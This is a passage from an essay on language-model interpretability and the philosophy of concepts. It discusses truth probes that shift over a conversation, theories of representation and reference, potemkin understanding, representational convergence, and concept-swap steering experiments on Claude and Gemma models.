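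The good fit doesn't show that a model uses the same "chef" vector for a chef who sees and a chef who is seen. Unrelated vectors for the two cases could fit just as well, provided that the contributions of subject, verb and object are added together. A smaller experiment gives some evidence of reuse, because the method could approximate combinations of word and role that were absent from its training data. However, all the sentences had the same structure, and the researchers chose the roles in advance. Nested sentences, or scenes with several crowns, would be a harder test.

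### Facts that change sides during a conversation

All these structures could stay fixed while the model runs. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a direction keeps its meaning from one turn to the next, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model.

They wrote yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each correct answer, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They added "Yes" and "No" to each question in turn, recorded the activation vector at that word, and fitted a logistic probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. If φ is the probe's score, its margin on a set of questions is

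margin = Σ [φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

A negative margin means that the probe tends to rank wrong answers above right ones.

In their first test, they told the model it was opposite day and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative, which suggests the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so the probe had to find a direction that kept its meaning when the expected answers were reversed.

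They then inserted conversations that the model hadn't taken part in, as if it had. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. These are the shares of questions that the model itself answered correctly:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
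| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The improved probe followed the same pattern. Its margin for general questions stayed positive through both conversations, but by the end its margin for questions about the topic was negative, meaning that the answers Lampinen and colleagues had labelled false lay further towards the "factual" side than those they had labelled true. For consciousness, the labels are correct only if a language model has no experiences, which some people would dispute. The chakra questions are less open to this objection.

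Results were similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. When it played two chatbots arguing about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with each change of speaker. Science-fiction stories on related subjects had much less effect. After one more exchange, in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras, the margin moved most of the way back but remained below zero. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that these shifts reflect the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in its stored knowledge.

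This makes it doubtful that the direction's meaning changed. It still separated true from false on general questions, so the claims about chakras may have moved along a direction that tracks what the model's current character accepts as true. Training the probe on different data might improve it, as it did for von Klinski and colleagues.

The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-weight version. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions no better than chance even without a conversation, so it couldn't be used for the main test. The study covers only a few conversations, most of them written to produce dramatic changes.

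The conversation also changed the effect of steering. Before the conversation, steering along one direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras, but afterwards the same direction made it more likely to answer "no". For the consciousness questions, the direction had the same effect before and after.

A researcher who trains a truth probe once on short prompts therefore can't assume that it will work in a long conversation. Checking the probe partway through has to include claims about the conversation's topic whose truth the researcher knows independently, because the probe could classify a few general facts correctly while labeling true claims about the topic as false and false ones as true.

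A probe may also become outdated when developers train the model further. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. In both, a linear probe separated reasoning problems from factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00, but the two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.445. This is weak evidence, since the model is very small and a classifier using only vocabulary reached 0.99. A low cosine similarity doesn't prove that the old probe would fail, as Ying and colleagues showed for truth directions. The direct test is to run the old probe on the new model's activations.

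## Whether a direction amounts to understanding a concept

People may disagree about whether a network understands a concept even when a direction for it separates new examples, responds to many surface forms and changes the network's output. Beckmann and Queloz argue that some features meet the conditions for a limited kind of understanding, against the view that language models only match statistical patterns in text. Their extreme case of mindless competence is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The table could contain exactly the replies a person would give. Good answers alone therefore can't show understanding, so Beckmann and Queloz base their argument on what happens inside the model.

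### The argument from same-tracking

It can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. To understand something is to grasp the connections between its parts or aspects.
2. A concept connects the different ways in which one thing can appear.
3. A feature does the same job if it responds to those different appearances and the network uses it to produce behaviour.
4. Some features in language models do this.
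5. These models therefore have a functional analogue of conceptual understanding.

Many philosophers accept something like the first premise. The second draws on Ruth Millikan's idea of same-tracking, which is recognising one thing as the same across different encounters. Someone who same-tracks a bridge can treat a postcard, a name and a view from a ferry as encounters with one object, and apply what she learns from one to the others. Beckmann and Queloz base the fourth premise on evidence such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

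The third premise is the easiest to doubt. A postal machine that reads handwritten digits connects thousands of differently shaped sevens to one internal state and uses it to route letters. The machine seems to satisfy the premise, but few people would say that it understands the number seven. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that they claim only an analogue of one function of concepts, and that this is the lowest of their three tiers. They also acknowledge that the connections that matter most for understanding are often explanatory. Same-tracking doesn't provide explanations. For example, a person can recognise a bridge from every angle without knowing what holds it up.

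### From a correlate to a representation

A feature might also correlate with the bridge without being about it. Beckmann and Queloz raise this objection themselves, noting that any network that compresses text efficiently needs internal quantities that correlate with whatever produced the text. Similarly, tree rings correlate with past rainfall, but a tree doesn't use them as a record of the weather.

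Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together make an internal state R a representation of a feature z:

- Information: R carries information about z.
- Exploitability: the system can use this information.
- Behaviour: using it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to z.
- Role: R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

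The first condition uses mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

H(R) is the uncertainty about R, and H(R | z) is the uncertainty that remains once z is known. Suppose half of all passages mention the bridge, and the feature is active on exactly those passages. H(R) is then 1 bit and H(R | z) is 0, so the feature carries 1 bit of information about whether a passage mentions the bridge. If the feature were active on a random half of the passages, it would carry none.

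Mutual information is symmetric, so a mention of the bridge also carries 1 bit of information about the feature, although nobody would say that the mention represents the feature. The other conditions remove this symmetry. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it. Someone who uses the map to find her way relies on the information about streets, so for her the map represents the streets and not the ink. If she used it only to soak up spilled milk, she would be using the map but not its information.

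Beckmann and Queloz present causal role and exploitation as requirements. Yetman claims that the four conditions are jointly sufficient but takes no position on whether they are necessary, so a feature that fails one might still be a representation. Yetman also leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text, and whether their representations amount to concepts.

### When a network exploits a structure

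In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) looks more closely at the exploitation of structural correspondences, in which relations among a model's internal states mirror relations among things outside the model. For example, some language models give similar activation vectors to the names of similar colours. Almost any structure corresponds to something, so Williams asks two further questions about each correspondence.

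The first question is whether the internal relations affect later processing. Williams takes an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which slight differences in colour between a person's neurons happen to correspond to some relation among objects around her. No process in her brain responds to the colour of neurons, so these differences represent nothing.

The second question is whether the match helps to explain success at a task. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses the distances between its own patterns, their match with the asteroids does not help to explain how the frog catches flies.

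Williams finds suggestive evidence of causal sensitivity in a 2024 experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They extracted the vector that a language model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and inserted it while the model processed other countries. It could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. By contrast, GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a circle but can't do arithmetic with days, so nothing shows that it uses the circle for that task.

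Yetman wouldn't require success. Someone who always reads north on her map as south gets lost as reliably as someone who reads it correctly finds her way, and it would be odd to say that only the second person has a map. Williams's requirement is stricter, but it gives a reason to prefer one possible content over another.

Some philosophers also require links to other concepts. In functional-role semantics, a state gets its meaning from its role in inference and behaviour. On this account, a network has the concept of a queen only if its representation of a queen also supports inferences, such as that a queen is a monarch and a person. A direction that only made the word "queen" more likely would not be enough.

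### How a feature could be wrong

A concept can be misapplied. Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge feature is strongly active on a photograph of a similar red bridge in Lisbon. This is an error if the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, but not if it represents red suspension bridges. The activations are the same in both cases, so something else must determine which of the two the feature represents.

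On selection accounts, what an internal state represents depends on the history of its selection. A frog snaps at small black moving things because enough of them were flies. The habit's function is to catch flies, so snapping at a black pellet is a mistake. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies theories of this kind to language models. Beckmann and Queloz explain that training is also a form of selection, because it reinforces some internal states for their effects. If training gave a feature the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge, its activation for the Lisbon bridge is an error.

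It is hard to say what training selected for. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and keep writing "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" is then wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict text. The first stage of training rewards only text prediction, so selection at that stage gives little reason to say that a feature is about Poland rather than about sentences that mention Poland.

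Many chat models then go through a second stage of training, in which people compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Williams argues that this stage rewards answers for what they mean. It's a better basis for content about the world, but an imperfect one. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would also prefer "Warsaw", so the training would select for what the raters believe.

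### Whether text alone can fix reference

Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text could never learn what words mean. They imagined two English speakers on separate islands who exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the line and answers in place of one of the speakers. Its replies about coconuts may be convincing, but the octopus has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

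Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that text is connected to the world, because people write about things they have dealt with and the world shapes what they write. They also point out that people can refer to things they've never encountered. Most of us have had no contact with enriched uranium, but we can talk about it because our use of the term goes back, through a chain of speakers, to people who have. A language model could be another link in such a chain.

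This is a good reply to the claim that every concept needs direct contact with its object, but it is less convincing for a system in which no concept has such contact. A person who learns about uranium from a book already knows from experience what metal, weight and danger are, whereas a text-only model learns these from text too. The psychologist Stevan Harnad compared earlier AI systems to someone learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

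Training a model on images as well as text may not settle whether it understands a concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained on complete recordings of what people saw, heard and did, which learns to predict the next moment of each recording. It would have a great deal of information about how things look and feel, but it would still be predicting only records of other people's contact with the world. They conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

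They also say that reference is not understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks them what is gained by showing that a model's states refer if this is no evidence that the model understands. One answer is that reference determines what would count as a mistake. Until we know whether a feature is about the Golden Gate Bridge or about sentences that mention it, we can't tell whether the model has applied it correctly.

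### Correct definitions, wrong applications

If a student can explain what a haiku is, a teacher usually assumes that she can also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when this inference is justified. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant string as valid or invalid, and write f* for the correct one. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions such that, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

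if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

An exam with good keystone questions can test whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. If someone thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, the mistake will show in her definition and in every haiku she writes. A language model might misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, so it could pass the exam and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend.

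"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40 per cent of the time at each of two tasks, producing an example and editing one. About 27 per cent of judgements about whether something was an example were wrong, compared with 50 per cent for guessing (the paper gives this as a rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is guessing). GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

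These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current ones. Whatever the rates are, a good definition of a haiku doesn't show that a model can recognize one. Its training text may have included hundreds of definitions, and it can give a good one without using whatever it uses to classify poems.

Beckmann and Queloz can accommodate this, since they think a model combines memorised text and crude rules of thumb with more sophisticated mechanisms. On their view, a model that fails to apply a concept may still have the relevant feature but not have used it. Opiełka and colleagues give this reply some support, since the concept vectors they studied could indicate the right relation even when the model answered wrongly. But if a model often fails to use a feature when the concept is needed, the feature does little of what a concept is supposed to do.

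Some of the failures are less strange than others, since many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would write one badly. Classification errors are more damaging to the case for understanding, because judging whether two words rhyme takes no talent for poetry.

### Good outputs from fractured representations

In 2025, Kumar and colleagues described a related problem in which two networks produce the same output from very different internal representations. They studied small networks that draw a picture by taking the coordinates of each point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. The researchers trained others by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures.

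The pictures were nearly identical, but the networks responded differently when the researchers changed a single weight. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, one change could open or close the mouth and leave the rest of the skull unchanged. In the trained network, changes mostly distorted the picture in ways that didn't match any part of a face. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because unrelated parts of the picture affect one another.

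The argument from same-tracking requires one representation to unify a thing's appearances. But a language model could answer correctly about the bridge in both English and Chinese by using a separate feature for each language, with no single feature connecting them. The averaging experiment by Dumas and colleagues is evidence against separate features for simple words.

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models may be fractured too. Each network they trained had to reproduce only one picture, so treating the mouth as a unit gave it no advantage. A language model is trained on many sentences about the same bridge, so reusing one representation is more efficient. This makes fractures less likely for common concepts than for rare ones. The reversal curse, in which a model can produce a description from a name but not the name from the description, looks like a fracture of this kind.

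### Whether two networks can share a concept

If networks with the same outputs can differ this much inside, it isn't obvious what it would mean for them to share a concept. Philosophers argued about this long before language models. In the 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed that the meaning of a mental state is its position in the space of a network's possible activation patterns. In his main example, colour, three kinds of signal in the visual system give each colour a position in a three-dimensional space, where orange lies nearer to red than to green. On his account, a concept is a region around a typical example, and two concepts are similar in meaning if their regions are close.

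Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in the 1990s that positions can be compared only within one space. On Churchland's account, two people can therefore share a concept only if their spaces have the same dimensions, and he needs to say what makes the dimensions the same. Saying that both dimensions represent brightness assumes an account of what a dimension represents, which the theory was supposed to provide. Identifying dimensions by their neurons would not work either, because no two brains have the same neurons.

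The problem is even clearer in a transformer's residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary, so whatever two models have in common can't be a coordinate.

In work published in 1998 and 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered by comparing distances between points. Suppose one network has two entries per vector and another has three:

| Colour | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
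| Red | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Orange | (3, 0) | (1, 1, 4) |
| Yellow | (3, 4) | (1, 5, 4) |

Two networks can represent colours at different coordinates, in spaces with different numbers of dimensions, and still have the same distances between the colours. For example, in both spaces red could be 3 from orange, orange 4 from yellow, and red 5 from yellow. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to classify colours, listed the distances between all pairs of colours in each network, and correlated the lists. The distances agreed closely even between networks that received the colours in different codes or had different numbers of hidden units. Churchland used this method to reply to Fodor and Lepore.

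Comparing the distances between points is a good way to compare two spaces, but it doesn't explain what the points represent. In the experiment with colours, the experimenters knew which vectors to compare because they had shown both networks the same colours. Without that information, three points separated by distances of 3, 4 and 5 could equally represent three musical notes or three towns. Williams makes this objection to structural correspondences in general. Matching distances also show only that two networks represent colours similarly, which is weaker than showing that they have the same concepts.

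### Whether separately trained models converge

Laakso and Cottrell's networks were small and all learned one task. Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a far more ambitious claim in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They tested it by checking whether two models give an item the same neighbours. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in models A and B, the score is

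average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

In tests using pictures and their captions, better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest scores were only about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. With ten neighbours per item, this means the models had fewer than two in common on average. That is still well above chance, which would give about 0.01 for 1,000 items.

Coelho Mollo and Millière cite an earlier result by Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, who compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images. A linear map could translate between the two kinds of latent space fairly precisely, and the match was better for larger models. This result is harder to dismiss than agreement between two language models, which may have been trained on much of the same text.

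Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that some measures of similarity between networks rise with network size even when there is no true correspondence. When they corrected for this, most of the agreement in overall geometry between language and vision models disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Mahner and colleagues' comparison of 162 vision models also complicates the hypothesis, because dimensions found in only one model contributed as much to that model's similarities as shared dimensions did.

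The remaining agreement between models makes it less likely that a model's groupings are accidents of its training. But it is only indirect evidence that models understand concepts. Two models can make the same mistake, and finding similar neighbourhoods in both doesn't show that either model uses them.

### One representation, several operations

To show that a model uses a representation, researchers need to change the representation and see whether different kinds of answers change to match. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a certain word, now or later in the text.

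A small change to a token's activation vector h at layer ℓ changes the final-layer vectors for that token and for later ones. The Jacobian matrix records how much each entry of a final vector changes for a small change in each entry of h. Because this depends on the context, they averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

If w is the vector that the model stores for scoring a token such as "France", the direction for that token at layer ℓ is

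v = Jᵀw

The vector v points in the direction in which a small change to h raises the score of "France" most, on average. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves vectors unchanged. Averaging matters because it leaves out effects that occur in only one context.

To test a direction, Gurnee and colleagues swapped two concepts. If an activation vector contains 0.9 of the France direction and 0.1 of the China direction, the swap gives it 0.1 of France and 0.9 of China and leaves everything outside the plane of the two directions unchanged.

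The researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction was prominent in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

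Claude was probably using "spider" before it had computed the number of legs. Swapping this intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This makes it less likely that the spider direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8".

*J-Space* (2026), a separate account of the work, was posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, with a similar prompt. "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 of 34. The test covered only reading, on one prompt, but it suggests that such directions aren't unique to Claude.

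The exploitation condition bears most directly on a further experiment, in which one swap had to serve several questions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China, Claude gave China's capital, language and continent in place of those of France. They repeated this for countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each:

| Strength of the swap | Intended answer ranked first |
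|---|---|
| Normal | 76 of 192 (40%) |
| Doubled | 101 of 192 (53%) |

The China swap is better evidence of a concept than Golden Gate Claude's repeated references to the bridge, which could have come from a direction that only promoted the words "Golden Gate Bridge". The China direction by definition promotes the word "China", but the swap led Claude to output "Beijing". Later layers must have used the direction as information about which country was meant and combined it with the prompt's question. Yetman's condition requires a system to use a representation in this way, and functional-role semantics requires this kind of link to other concepts.

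The success rate is still modest. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present along its direction, and swaps of number words had the lowest success rate. Either Claude handles small numbers in some other way, or the directions for number words don't match its representation of numbers. The doubled swaps are weaker evidence about normal processing, because they add more of the new concept than the model had of the original.

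### What one direction leaves out

A second group of experiments gives a reason to doubt that each concept has a single representation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in a language such as Spanish, without naming the language, and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar across eight passages.

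The swap affected only the tasks in which Claude had to name the language or reason about it, although "Spanish" was about equally prominent in all four tasks. A researcher who only read the activations would have wrongly assumed that Claude used the direction in each of them. Something else must carry the information that keeps Claude's grammar and vocabulary Spanish.

People show a similar division, since a native speaker can finish a Spanish sentence without thinking about which language she is speaking. The division therefore doesn't show that Claude lacks the concept, but it complicates Beckmann and Queloz's picture of one unifying representation.

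The same division appears within directions found by other methods. Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for each concept by averaging activations and subtracting the average for other concepts, much like a difference in means. Only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in a typical vector lay in the part built from a few word directions. In a task where Claude thought of an item and then named it, swapping one item for another along this part put the new item among the five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time. Swaps along the rest of the vector did so 5 per cent of the time. Most of a concept's difference in means may therefore have little to do with what the model can report.

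In its basic form, the method covers only single-token words, so it provides no direction for "Golden Gate Bridge". It also favours representations that the model can put into words, so it could miss a concept that affects behaviour but is never available for report. Gurnee and colleagues compare their results with global workspace theory, an account of how information becomes available for report and reasoning in the human brain, but they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

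### What would count against calling a feature a concept

One test that follows from these arguments is whether a feature labelled "royalty" responds to royalty itself or only to the words usually associated with it. If the feature were strongly active on "queen-size bed" and "Burger King" but inactive on a description of a woman who inherited a throne, it would be tracking words. The description would have to avoid words such as "crown" and "palace", because a feature that tracks words could respond to those too.

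Another test is to add the royalty feature while the model reads about a farmer. Replies that mention crowns and castles would show only that the direction promotes certain words. If the model has a concept of royalty, its answers about how to address the farmer and what his eldest child will inherit should also change. If these answers stay the same, that would be evidence against labeling the feature "royalty", provided the model can answer such questions about real monarchs and the researcher has tried several strengths and layers.

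The label would also be doubtful if the model used separate directions to define royalty, recognise it and reason about it, and changing one did not affect the others. The model might still do everything someone with the concept can do, but no single feature would connect the different appearances of royalty, so the argument from same-tracking would not apply to any of the three directions.

A few mistakes are weak evidence that a network lacks a concept, because people misapply their concepts too. Someone who thinks whales are fish still has a concept of fish. Mistakes would matter more if they formed a pattern that fitted another label better. Suppose a feature labelled "royalty" was active on actors in crowns and guests at a costume party, but not on a king in a tracksuit. Someone defending the label could call these errors, but "people in regal dress" would fit every case. To keep the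 "royalty" label, they would need evidence that training had reinforced the feature because it tracked monarchs, not because it tracked their clothes.
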